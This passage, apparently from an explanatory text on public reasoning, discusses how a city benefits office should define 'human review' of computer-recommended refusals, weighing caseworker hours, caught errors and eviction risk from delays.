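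The office can't remove the phrase "human review" from its past refusals, and a judge will have to decide what the bylaw requires. The letters are easier to fix, because they could say that a caseworker spent about 90 seconds checking a computer's recommendation. For future cases, the council can replace "human review" with a rule about how much of each application a caseworker must read. If Lena instead defined the phrase herself, without telling the council how much money her definition would save her office, she would show two of Shields's four signs.

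The remaining question is what the new rule should be. Reading each application in full would take 20 minutes, or about 333 hours a month instead of 25. If this caught 54 of the 60 mistakes, 34 more people each month would get money they were entitled to. But with the same staff, all applicants would wait three weeks for an answer instead of one, and landlords would evict some of them in the meantime.

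Lena and Omar may disagree about how many evictions the delay would cause, and court records could help them estimate the number. Even if they agreed on it, Omar might think it worse for the city to refuse someone wrongly than to pay many people late, and Lena might think the opposite. They would then disagree about priorities, and could explain why without using the phrase "human review". They might also notice that the extra 308 hours are about the work of two full-time caseworkers, and together ask the council for the money.
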